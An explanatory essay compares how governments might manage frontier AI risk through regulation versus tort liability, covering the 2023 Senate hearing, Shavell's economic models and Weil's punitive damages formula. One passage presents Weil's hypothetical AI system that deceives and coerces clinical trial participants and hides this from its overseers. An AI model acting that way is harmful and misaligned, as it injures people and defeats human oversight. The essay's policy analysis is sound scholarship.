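# Government as Risk Manager or Liability in Court: How Korea, Japan, China, the EU and the United States Approach AI Harm

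## What are the rival ideas about who should manage AI risk?

Artificial intelligence systems can injure people, cost them money and, in extreme cases, help cause disasters. Policy scholars disagree about who should look for these dangers, decide how much danger is tolerable and pay when things go wrong. Some would give most of this work to government, which would write safety rules, test systems and cover the losses that nobody else can. Others would leave developers freer to make their own choices and let courts make them pay for the harm that results. Korea, Japan, China, the European Union and the United States all combine the two approaches, in different proportions.

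The disagreement matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, because some people think they pose a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of mass death, or of an economic loss too large for any company to compensate. Statutes define "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" in their own ways. An arrangement that handles harm from a chatbot's bad tax advice well may handle catastrophic risk poorly.

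### The exchange at the 2023 Senate hearing

On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee questioned three witnesses about AI: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a professor and frequent critic of the industry. Much of the discussion was about a new agency. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the session, Altman proposes one that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities, could withdraw the licence, and would require models to pass specific safety tests before release. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which systems he meant, Altman suggested a compute threshold, so that a legal duty would apply to models trained with more than a set number of operations. He thought this was the easiest line to draw, though perhaps not the best, and said it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient.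 He preferred to define the line by what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents. Marcus leaned towards an approach like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a developer would have to persuade outside scientists that a system's benefits outweigh its harms before getting a licence.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, objected that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, records that he then asked the witnesses: "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He proposed that Congress create a federal right of action, which would let anyone harmed by the technology sue, alone or as part of a group. Altman was puzzled because he thought people could already sue. Marcus answered that existing laws predate AI and leave gaps, and that Hawley's plan would make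 a lot of lawyers wealthy but work too slowly, because litigation "can take a decade or more". When Hawley asked whether that was slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways it was. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation is itself powerful, and gave the example of IBM facing a $100 billion claim.

Marcus and Hawley were partly addressing different issues. Marcus was concerned with the years between an injury and a judgment, while Hawley was thinking of deterrence, which can start the day a company's lawyers read the statute. But a threat that takes ten years to carry out deters less, so the delay weakens Hawley's argument too.

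Neither man held a pure position. Marcus said he was not asking to take litigation "off the table", and earlier in the session he had named regulatory capture as one of the perils of a new agency. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, warned that companies would "run circles around" even ten new agencies if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. A month later, in The Kansas City Star's *Josh Hawley's solution to concerns about artificial intelligence?* (2023), Hawley again preferred an individual right to sue over agencies that industry captures. In March 2026, Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026) described him as a leading Republican sceptic of AI who was sponsoring bills to constrain its makers.

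### Two framings, and two companions of liability

Altman's licensing plan belongs to the state-as-risk-manager framing, in which government should identify AI risks, decide what level is acceptable, enforce precautions, and bear or spread the remaining losses. This framing usually relies on ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as speed limits for drivers or testing, reporting and approval duties for AI developers. Hawley's plan belongs to the liability-driven framing, in which the duty to pay for harm, enforced in court, should be the main reason developers take care. This framing relies on ex post liability, an obligation to pay that arises after harm occurs, such as a driver's obligation to pay for a car he dented.

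The case for liability rests largely on the idea that AI companies are better placed than government to work out how to make their systems safe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, explained it in a 2024 interview, Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The price of an AI product reflects what the buyer and seller want, but not the danger to third parties. Making the company pay for harm to third parties gives it a reason to consider that danger. Government does not need to know which precautions work, and Weil doubts that anyone yet does, including the leading laboratories. The company has the engineers, so it should work that out, and if it is not confident in a system, it should have a reason to wait six months for better tools.

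The case for having the state manage AI risk starts from harms that no payment can undo. If a danger is foreseeable, preventing it is usually cheaper than compensating for it, and when the harm is large enough, prevention may be the only remedy. This argument depends on foresight, and Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They want governments to spend heavily now on expertise, information and legal powers, but to hold back from detailed rules until the need is clear. This approach still makes the state the risk manager, since officials would be the ones watching for dangers.

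Two other ideas often appear alongside liability. One relies on markets, chiefly insurance. A company that fears lawsuits buys cover, and the insurer, with its own money at stake, can charge risky customers more or refuse them. This depends on liability, because a company that nobody can sue has little to insure against. The other idea is self-regulation, in which companies set and keep their own commitments, perhaps with the help of soft law, which is official guidance that is not legally binding. Winter and Bullock give the libertarian writer Adam Thierer as its representative. He favours "permissionless innovation", with government enforcing existing laws and helping industry write voluntary standards.

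They reply to Thierer that nobody would leave the private purchase of nuclear weapons to the market, so anyone who takes the hands-off position tacitly assumes that AI will never become comparably dangerous. That seems right, but the example is also a problem for anyone who would rely on lawsuits alone, since a claim against whoever levelled a city would recover only a small fraction of the loss.

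### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Scratching a stranger's car with a key is an example. Most of the argument about AI concerns three kinds of tort liability and one kind of award.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In a standard case, a driver reads a text message and hits a cyclist. The cyclist has to show that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury, which normally means that the injury would not have happened without the breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) notes that American courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost revenue. An AI system can cause large losses of this kind without physically harming anyone.

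Strict liability makes someone liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* gives the example of wild animals kept as pets. If a pet tiger mauls a neighbour, its owner pays no matter how secure the cage was.

Product liability makes a producer legally responsible for harm caused by a defective product. In August 1942 Gladys Escola, a waitress in Merced, California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. She could hardly have known what had gone wrong at the bottling plant. She won her case in 1944, and Justice Roger Traynor argued in a separate opinion that producers should be strictly liable for such injuries. American law later broadly adopted his view. According to the Congressional Research Service, a claimant today must generally prove that a commercial seller sold the product,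 that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove carelessness. One reason courts give is that a business is often better able to bear the loss than the injured person.

Punitive damages are damages above the victim's loss, meant to punish or deter. Suppose a drunk driver races through a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg. A jury might award the pedestrian $50,000 for the injury and another $200,000 to punish the driver's recklessness. Weil told Filan that current American law allows such awards only for malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how far they may exceed the compensation.

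### Moss's theory of government as risk manager

David Moss, a professor at Harvard Business School, set out a general theory in *When All Else Fails: Government as the Ultimate Risk Manager* (2002), which is about American economic history, not AI. Moss (2008) summarized the argument in *Risk, Responsibility, and the Role of Government*, which gives lawmakers three ways to manage a risk. They can reduce it directly, as when they restrict lead in paint. They can shift it from one party to another, or onto the government itself. They can also spread it over many people, through public insurance such as unemployment benefit or by requiring private insurance, as with cars.

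Moss gives three reasons why private markets do not manage all risks on their own. The first is that one party to an insurance contract knows more than the other. The second is that people misjudge their own risks (in one survey, the vast majority of drivers rated themselves safer than the median). The third, which bears most directly on an AI catastrophe, is that any private firm, however big, can fail before it keeps its promise.

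Moss treats product liability law as a tool of public risk management, alongside Social Security and deposit insurance. He writes that strict liability for defective products shifts risk from consumers to producers and distributors, with no taxation and little bureaucracy.

Moss cites exploding bottles as evidence that liability law works. An estimated 32,000 Americans went to emergency rooms in 1974 with injuries related to fizzy-drink bottles, and 28 per cent of the injuries in the underlying sample came from bottles that exploded spontaneously. Later searches of two injury databases found 12 and 22 injuries for 1990, and 5 and 7 for 2000. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is a national extrapolation and Moss presents the later ones as cases found in databases, but it is hard to doubt that injuries fell. A trade magazine reported in 1976 that safer packaging would cut the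 bottlers' liability costs. Still, the episode doesn't show that lawsuits caused the decline, because federal product-safety regulation was growing in the same years. Moss credited both liability law and safety regulation in The American Prospect (2009).

Moss also counts limited liability as government risk management, because legislators shifted risk by writing a rule, starting with New York's 1811 law for manufacturing companies. When a company fails, its shareholders lose only what they invested, and unpaid creditors bear the remaining losses. He thinks limited liability did not lead to widespread recklessness, because lenders monitor the companies they lend to.

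That explanation works for banks and bondholders but fits AI harm rather poorly. A person injured by a model never chose to lend to its developer and had no chance to inspect its books or charge a higher rate. *Hummel on Moss* (2013) reports Moss's finding that protecting shareholders from such involuntary creditors was only a minor motive for the laws. The laws still provide that protection, which contributes to what lawyers call the judgment-proof problem, where liability only weakly deters a company whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause.

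### A difference of degree, and four questions

If Moss is right, the liability-driven framing also describes a form of government risk management, because legislators and judges choose who bears the loss and public officials enforce the judgment. Hawley and Altman differed over how much of the remaining work officials should do. The state framing, as defined above, is narrower than Moss's idea because it covers only arrangements in which officials themselves search for dangers, set limits and answer for the remaining risk. Many positions fall between the two framings. Weil, for example, accepts prescriptive safety rules if the statute includes a savings clause stating that they do not displace tort claims.

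A system's place on this scale depends on who looks for the risk, who decides what is acceptable, when the law acts, and who bears the residual loss, meaning the part that neither the company nor its insurers can pay.

| Approach | Who looks for the risk? | Who decides what is acceptable? | When does the law act? | Who bears the residual loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State as risk manager | Officials, with power to demand tests and reports | Legislators and regulators | Before harm | Government, by design |
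| Liability | Developers; after an injury, claimants and their experts | Developers first, then judges and juries | After harm, though the threat works earlier | Victims, unless government steps in |
| Insurance | Insurers | Insurers, by setting prices and refusing cover | After harm, through the liability that the policy covers | Victims, unless government steps in |
| Self-regulation | Developers | Developers | Only where existing law already applies | Victims, unless government steps in |

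The residual loss can be very large. As Weil understands it, current insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so that sum covers about a thousand deaths, as Filan calculated in reply.

"Unless government steps in" is also an important qualification in that table, because modern governments usually do step in. Moss contrasts two presidents. Grover Cleveland vetoed relief for drought victims in Texas in 1887, arguing that the people should not expect government to support them. George W. Bush signed $10.5 billion of emergency aid after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and called it a down payment. Americans now expect the federal government to act as insurer of last resort, regardless of what the statutes provide.

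Moss draws a lesson from this about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. He argues that the worst combination is a hands-off policy in good times and a rescue in bad times. When Congress began to insure bank deposits in 1933, it set up federal supervision of the banks in the same legislation. In the 1980s, however, the government loosened the rules for savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender, while raising their insurance cover, and the associations then took wild risks.

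The analogy with AI is loose. Insured depositors stop checking on their bank, but the future victims of an AI model were never checking on anyone, and relief paid to them would not save the developer's shareholders. Still, as with banks, if taxpayers will end up paying for a catastrophe anyway, their government has a reason to inspect the models beforehand, even in a country that prefers to settle ordinary harm in court.

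## When does theory favour lawsuits, and when government rules?

Economists judge lawsuits and safety rules by how close each brings people to taking the right amount of care and how much each costs to run. Much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (published in a journal in 1984), Shavell (1983) named four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue that party, and how much each system costs to administer.

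Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives the example of a man felling a tree in his backyard that could hit his neighbour's garage. Here all four factors favour lawsuits. No agency could know much about that particular tree, the man can probably afford to repair a garage, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and if the tree misses, nobody spends anything on officials or courts. Shavell contrasts this with nuclear accidents, asbestos and drugs with harmful side effects. In those cases, losses can exceed a firm's assets, victims may struggle to trace an illness to its source, and it may take an epidemiologist to judge the danger. Governments regulate such activities heavily, and Shavell thinks they are broadly right to.

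### Frontier AI and the four factors

Developers know more than officials about their own models. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, complain that frontier developers reveal so little about their safety practices that checking them falls largely to the companies themselves or to contracted evaluators. This knowledge gap favours liability on both Shavell's and Weil's reasoning. But Weil admits that even developers may not know which precautions work, and Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that anyone will ever perfectly solve the problems of understanding and controlling AI systems.

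Officials may also know things that developers do not. Shavell extended his theory to a danger that a whole industry shares but only the regulator can see. If companies underestimate it, they take too little care even when they expect to pay for every accident, and a rule can work better than liability. With AI, the obvious candidates for such knowledge are secret intelligence about who is trying to build a biological weapon, and reports of near misses from rival companies. Ball points out that rivals risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly, so an intermediary has to collect it.

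The chance of a lawsuit varies with the kind of harm. Shavell gives three reasons why victims may not sue: they cannot trace the source, the injury appears only years later, or the loss is spread across so many victims that none finds a case worthwhile. A pensioner who loses $3,000 to a fraudster with a cloned voice will probably never learn whose software cloned it, and could not afford to litigate over that sum. A business whose AI agent has deleted its customer records is much better placed to sue, since it knows the supplier and has the logs.

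Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, shows that lawsuits cost less to administer than regulation because courts examine conduct only when harm has occurred, while regulators check it regardless. The paper suggests that courts should therefore examine conduct in more detail than inspectors do. For much the same reason, *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 chapter from the National Academy of Engineering, favours the tort system for very unlikely events. However, it favours regulation where companies could not pay for the injuries they cause. An AI catastrophe may be both very unlikely and cause far more harm than the company could pay for, so the two recommendations conflict.

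### What a company with too little to lose will do

Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of harm at that level of spending, and H the size of the harm. Multiplying p(x) by H gives the expected harm, the average loss if the same gamble were repeated many times. Society wants the cost of care and the expected harm, taken together, to be as small as possible:

x + p(x)H

Each extra dollar of care makes harm less likely, but by less than the dollar before it. It is best to stop spending at the point where another dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. The great attraction of strict liability is that a company that always had to pay for all of H would weigh the same costs as society, and would choose the same level of care without any official telling it to.

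Now suppose the company's assets, W, are smaller than H. It cannot lose more than it has, so it minimises a different sum:

x + p(x)W

This is the judgment-proof problem. In Shavell's example (*The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986), a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000.

A hypothetical AI company has assets of $50 billion and a model that could cause a $1 trillion disaster. A precaution costing $100 million a year would cut the yearly probability of the disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

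| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $0 | $100 million |
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Expected payment by the company | $50 million | $25 million |
| Total cost to society | $1 billion | $600 million |
| Total cost to the company | $50 million | $125 million |

The precaution costs $100 million and reduces society's expected harm by $500 million. It saves the company only $25 million, so the company declines it. Under strict liability, the precaution would be worth buying only if the company had more than $200 billion in assets, or more than $400 billion if there were only a 50% chance that anyone would sue successfully.

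Nobody can measure such probabilities for a real model, and no developer could honestly say that a given precaution halves the risk. The direction of the result doesn't depend on them, though, because this company counts only five cents of every dollar of harm whatever the probability.

In the table, the precaution is worth a net $400 million a year to society, so a government could spend almost that much each year making this one company adopt it and still leave society better off. It should not need to spend that much. Ball notes that only a small number of firms build frontier systems, and that a government can monitor them without a massive increase in state capacity. The cost of inspectors is therefore a poor reason to leave a trillion-dollar risk to the courts, although it is a good reason to leave them harms such as falling trees.

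Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, the precaution only halves the company's chance of having to pay, whereas under negligence it removes the liability if courts regard it as reasonable care. The precaution would then save the company $50 million a year. That is still too little for this company to buy it, but a company with more than $100 billion now would. This advantage disappears if nobody can predict what a court will call reasonable, which is a real difficulty for frontier AI.

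Limited assets also distort a company's decision whether to go ahead at all. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions, only because it could never have to pay them in full. Suppose the AI company's model earns it $300 million a year and benefits nobody else. Even with the precaution, the model costs society $600 million a year, so the company should not release it. But the company would make $250 million a year without the precaution, after allowing for liability, and $175 million with it. A rule requiring the precaution would therefore make the model safer without keeping it off the market. Shavell argues that safety standards generally have this limit, because a company that meets them still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. A licence that officials can refuse, like the one Altman proposed to the Senate,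 could stop the release, but the officials would have to judge the model's benefits as well as its dangers.

Shavell finds problems with several other remedies. Requiring companies to hold assets equal to the largest harm they could cause, $1 trillion in the example, would exclude some that could easily pay for the expected harm of $500 million a year. Making parent companies liable helps only if they have their own money at stake and some control over the risk. The threat of prison can deter people who have few assets to lose, but criminal punishment is expensive for society. Compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for smaller accidents that point to an uninsurable risk, are also meant to make the company take account of the missing $950 billion.

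### Evidence from Texas

Oil and gas drilling provides some evidence that companies behave like this. In 2001 Texas began to require drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers set premiums based on a firm's safety record and its ability to pay environmental costs. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the state's administrative data to show that small firms' environmental outcomes then improved substantially and that these firms produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, while some high-cost drilling, which may have done more harm than good, stopped.

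This result matches both parts of Shavell's prediction. Firms that could previously have used bankruptcy to avoid paying damages had been taking too little care and drilling too much. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from firms having more to lose and how much from insurers' scrutiny. The policy was also a government rule that made liability more effective, so the result can't show that either regulation or liability would have worked alone.

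The firms that changed most were small, and most frontier developers are not. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, rightly object that the judgment-proof problem cannot be the whole explanation for regulation, because governments often regulate large corporations with ample resources and insurance. But the formula depends on the ratio of assets to harm, so a company worth $50 billion is as badly placed to pay for a $1 trillion disaster as a driller worth $50,000 is to pay for a $1 million spill. Large companies can also reduce the assets available to pay damages by putting hazardous work into a subsidiary with little money.

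### Officials under the same test

The federal government also has oil wells on its land, and was much slower to act. It requires companies to post bonds, which is money set aside to pay for plugging wells and restoring the site. Accountable.US (2023), an advocacy group, found that the minimum bonds dated from the 1950s and 1960s and that the Bureau of Land Management had not updated them since, even for inflation. The minimum bond was a simple number in a mature industry, so this delay is a reason to doubt that an agency would keep up with AI.

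Technology moves faster than legislatures and agencies can, which Winter and Bullock call the "pacing problem". Rules also tend to persist once made, so a hasty rule may be worse than a late one. Ball gives an example of how quickly an AI rule can become outdated. Several laws and proposals identified frontier models by compute thresholds or similar tests. Developers then began to produce "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training. Many of the thresholds would not have covered these models, although they were plainly at the frontier. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, since companies change less often.

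Regulators are slow partly because they lack information. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows the average danger in an industry but not the danger each company poses, so its rule is too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Real regulators may not even know the average. Winter and Bullock point out that the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year for over a decade. An agency overseeing AI would face similarly rapid growth and would depend on the companies for most of its data.

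That dependence makes capture easier. Hawley's complaint about agencies can be true even if no one is bribed. A handful of companies care intensely about each rule, employ most of the people who understand the subject, and may later hire the officials who wrote the rule. The public has a larger total stake, but it is divided among many people who each have little at stake. Shavell accepts that interest groups influence the choice between liability and regulation in practice, and says that his theory matches practice only very approximately.

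Governments also promote the industries they supervise. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged nuclear power and regulated its safety. At the time of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" in the way Japan governed its reactors before the disaster. Serious safety problems persisted while everyone followed the formal procedures. Governments can also promote an industry through liability law. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry must pay for radiological damage but, as Kierans and colleagues note, does not limit the damage itself. A government that wants its country to lead in AI has a similar conflict between promoting the industry and regulating it.

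Officials also have a judgment-proof problem. Someone who approves a model that does $1 trillion of damage can lose a job and a reputation, which is a much smaller fraction of the harm than the AI company's 5 per cent. Officials don't share in the company's profits, so they are less tempted to gamble, but they may be too cautious instead, because the public blames regulators for accidents and seldom for inventions that never arrived. Winter and Bullock, describing the libertarian case against regulation, say that barriers to nuclear power have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

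Finally, the expectation of a government rescue weakens deterrence if the rescue would cover the company and not only its victims. If the invented company's shareholders expected the government to step in after they had lost $10 billion of their $50 billion, the precaution would be worth only $5 million a year to them, instead of $25 million. Governments are most tempted to rescue companies that have become essential, and frontier developers hope to become essential.

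All this is a reason to expect less from regulators, but not nothing. If an agency ordered the right precaution only one year in four, and in the other three made the company waste $100 million on a useless one, it would still save society an average of $25 million a year, before its own running costs. Liability alone saves nothing in this case, because the company never takes the precaution. But if the disaster cost only $10 billion, the precaution would not be worth buying, and the same agency would make society worse off.

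### Why use both?

Shavell recommends using both liability and regulation in most situations, and illustrates this with a numerical example. An accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the party. Each party knows how much harm it would cause, but the regulator knows only that all amounts in this range are equally common. If the regulator acts alone, its best standard is based on the average harm of $55,000 and requires every party to spend $86.12 on care. Liability can adjust to each party's circumstances, but it is weaker when parties have limited assets or might avoid a lawsuit.

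| Each party's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better if used alone | Best required spending if both are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, combining liability and regulation works better than using either alone. The regulator can relax its standard because fear of lawsuits will lead most of the more dangerous parties to exceed it, and the standard sets a minimum for the rest. In the bottom row, the threat of a lawsuit is so weak that nobody does more than the rule requires, so liability adds nothing. At the opposite extreme, if every party could pay in full and victims always sued, liability alone would be best, and any binding rule would make the outcome worse.

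Each party in this example poses a single risk, while a frontier developer poses many. The developer is better placed than anyone in the top row for a faulty answer that costs a customer $1 million, but far worse placed than anyone in the bottom row for a $1 trillion disaster. For AI, the case for using both lawsuits and rules therefore becomes something like a case for dividing harms between them by size. Courts can deal with ordinary injuries, which are too varied for officials to foresee, and governments have to rely mainly on rules for catastrophes.

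The division is imperfect because one precaution may serve both purposes. A system that monitors users for signs of fraud might also detect somebody asking how to culture a pathogen. Liability for fraud could then incidentally provide some protection against disaster, but it would give developers no reason to add safeguards that matter only for pathogens.

Uncertainty about the law is another reason to combine lawsuits with government rules. If companies can't tell how much care a court will require, some will spend too much on care and others too little. A published minimum standard can correct some of this. It should still be lower than it would be without liability, because the risk of being sued still leads companies to do more than it requires.

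### When should compliance be an excuse?

A country with both rules and lawsuits must decide what happens when a company follows the rules but still hurts somebody. In *Coordinating Sanctions in Tort*, Logue asks how tort law should adjust, if at all, when an agency already regulates an activity extensively. Most American courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, but a company that complied with the statute can still be found negligent.

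Shavell's figures show why this makes sense. In the top row of the table, a party that would cause $100,000 of harm spends about $89 on care because it fears a lawsuit. If compliance fully excused it from liability, it would spend only the required $70, and an accident would become more than six times as likely. The regulator set the standard low because it expected liability to induce further care.

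Courts treat industry custom in a similar way. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Many tugs lacked one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could save, and the court still found a breach of the duty of care. A court might also find an AI developer in breach if it did only what its rivals did.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer make the best case for limiting a company's liability when a regulator has found its product safe. A company with a safe product may decide not to sell it for fear that a jury will wrongly find it unsafe, even if the public would have gained more from the product than the company would. In their example, some nuclear plants have safe designs that need no extra precautions, and others have unsafe designs that do. A regulator examines each design in advance. If the law limits liability for the designs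 it finds safe, companies build more safe plants.

How far a regulator's approval should limit liability depends on the regulator's mistakes. If it never approves an unsafe plant, a finding of safety should excuse the company completely. If it sometimes does, a complete excuse is still best as long as an unsafe plant without precautions would do more good than harm. Otherwise, courts should only reduce the damages, leaving them high enough to discourage some of the unsafe plants. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that a complete excuse might suit vaccines and other drugs but not aeroplanes. The US Supreme Court has instead held, on what they call subtle jurisdictional grounds, that federal approval blocks tort claims over medical devices but not over drugs.

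On this reasoning, a frontier model that could cause a catastrophe is a poor candidate for a complete excuse. Regulators cannot yet reliably tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and an unsafe one without precautions could easily do more harm than good. Schwartzstein and Shleifer also leave the judgment-proof problem out of their theory, in which companies avoid useful work because they fear paying the full damages. Bankruptcy already protects the invented AI company from 95 per cent of the bill for a $1 trillion disaster, leaving it with an expected liability of $50 million a year, so a further excuse would do little to encourage useful work.

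A limited exemption from liability makes more sense for ordinary harm, where the company would pay in full and a jury's mistakes could deter it. Ball proposes such an exemption, in which government-authorized private bodies would certify developers and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse. The danger is that this would remove liability where it works best. The benefit to the public would depend almost entirely on how well the certifiers could spot careless developers.

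## Can tort law deter a disaster too large to compensate?

A company with $50 billion to lose has no financial reason to prefer a $100 billion disaster to a $1 trillion one. Gabriel Weil thinks courts can give it one by making it pay earlier, when its model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that ordinary negligence is a better foundation than Weil's stricter rules, and that no form of liability can control the largest risks without regulators.

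### Weil's plan

Weil's article first circulated in January 2024, and the Oregon Law Review will publish it under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Harvard College's announcement of a talk by Weil (2026) lists the plan's three parts: strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

American courts already impose strict liability for a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes treating frontier AI much the same way. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, partly because developers admit they do not know what their systems can do.

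Courts might not agree that training a frontier model is abnormally dangerous. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many judges follow, an abnormally dangerous activity must be uncommon and must carry a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks that training a frontier model is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power, which leaves the size of the risk in dispute. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous capabilities will soon be widespread, and that courts have generally refused to apply the category to people who sell a dangerous thing, such as a gun, rather than use it. A legislature could remove these difficulties, and the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a bill that would.

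The insurance duty would take effect before any accident. As Weil (2024) explains in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, a developer could deploy a dangerous model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy or investors to put up enough capital to do without one.

The most original part of Weil's proposal is using punitive damages to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe, because nobody could collect the damages if it happened. Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average losses of $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is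 $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

### The formula, with an example

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that one claimant should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or deploying the model.
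- CP is the claimant's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected.
- EP is an elasticity. If precautions that halve this claimant's kind of injury also halve the uninsurable risk, it equals 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 per cent, it equals 0.2. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

Suppose that each year a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected uninsurable loss, N, is $100 million a year. CP is $50 million and CT is $500,000 a year, so CP divided by CT is 100. There is only one kind of accident, so EP and EA are equal and cancel out. The punitive award is therefore $10 billion. A company with a 1 in 100 chance of paying that award each year expects to pay an average of $100 million a year, which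 equals the risk it imposes on everyone else. Without punitive damages, a company with $50 billion of assets would count the disaster as a cost of only $500,000 a year.

The result depends on dividing by the harm the developer should have *expected*. Weil defines CT that way, but later in the same post he describes the task as estimating the compensable harm the system has actually done. If CT is the actual $50 million, the award falls to $100 million, and the company expects to pay only $1 million a year for a $100 million risk. His clinical trial example has the same flaw. An award of $2 billion covers the full risk only if a lawsuit of this kind was certain. If the chance was one in ten, the jury would need to award $20 billion.

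Awards on this scale would strain the constitutional limit on punitive damages, since the clinical trial award and the $10 billion are both 200 times the compensation. Weil also acknowledges that few AI claimants could prove malice or recklessness. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement to prove either, but they could not remove the constitutional limit. Weil prefers a statute to gradual change by judges, because the plan works only if companies know about the damages before they build the model. The 2024 draft of the article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would also send part of the money to an AI safety fund instead of to claimants.

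### Do precautions against small accidents prevent large ones?

Weil's plan assumes that the steps a company takes to avoid the small accident will also reduce the risk of the large one. Three precautions in the same example show when this assumption matters. The table leaves out the compensation itself, which is small by comparison.

| Precaution | Yearly fall in society's expected disaster loss | Company's yearly saving if the award stays at $10 billion | Company's yearly saving if juries recalculate the award |
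|---|---|---|---|
| Halves both risks | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Halves only the accident risk | $0 | $50 million | $0 |
| Halves only the disaster risk | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |

If juries recalculate the award perfectly, the company's savings match society's whether or not the precautions overlap. For instance, if a company halves only the accident risk, the award doubles to $20 billion and the company gains nothing. But if juries use a standard figure, or cannot tell how likely the accident was, the company does best by preventing small accidents and ignoring the disaster. Weil recognizes this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and says it is why the formula should weight elasticity heavily.

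But the elasticity term helps less than he suggests. It shifts punitive damages towards the accidents most closely tied to the disaster, so the victim of a deceptive AI agent would receive far more than the victim of a chatbot's libel. It has no effect if every kind of accident is loosely tied to the disaster. For example, with one kind of accident, EP divided by EA is 1 even when the elasticity is 0.2.

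Even a perfect jury cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company reduces the chance of the small accident to 1 in 10,000 a year but leaves the disaster as likely as before. The correct award is now $1 trillion, but the company has only $50 billion, so it expects to pay at most $5 million a year instead of $100 million. For this company, the correct award exceeds what it can pay once the chance of the accident falls below 1 in 500. The judgment-proof problem then returns, and a company can cause it deliberately by preventing small accidents without making the disaster less likely.

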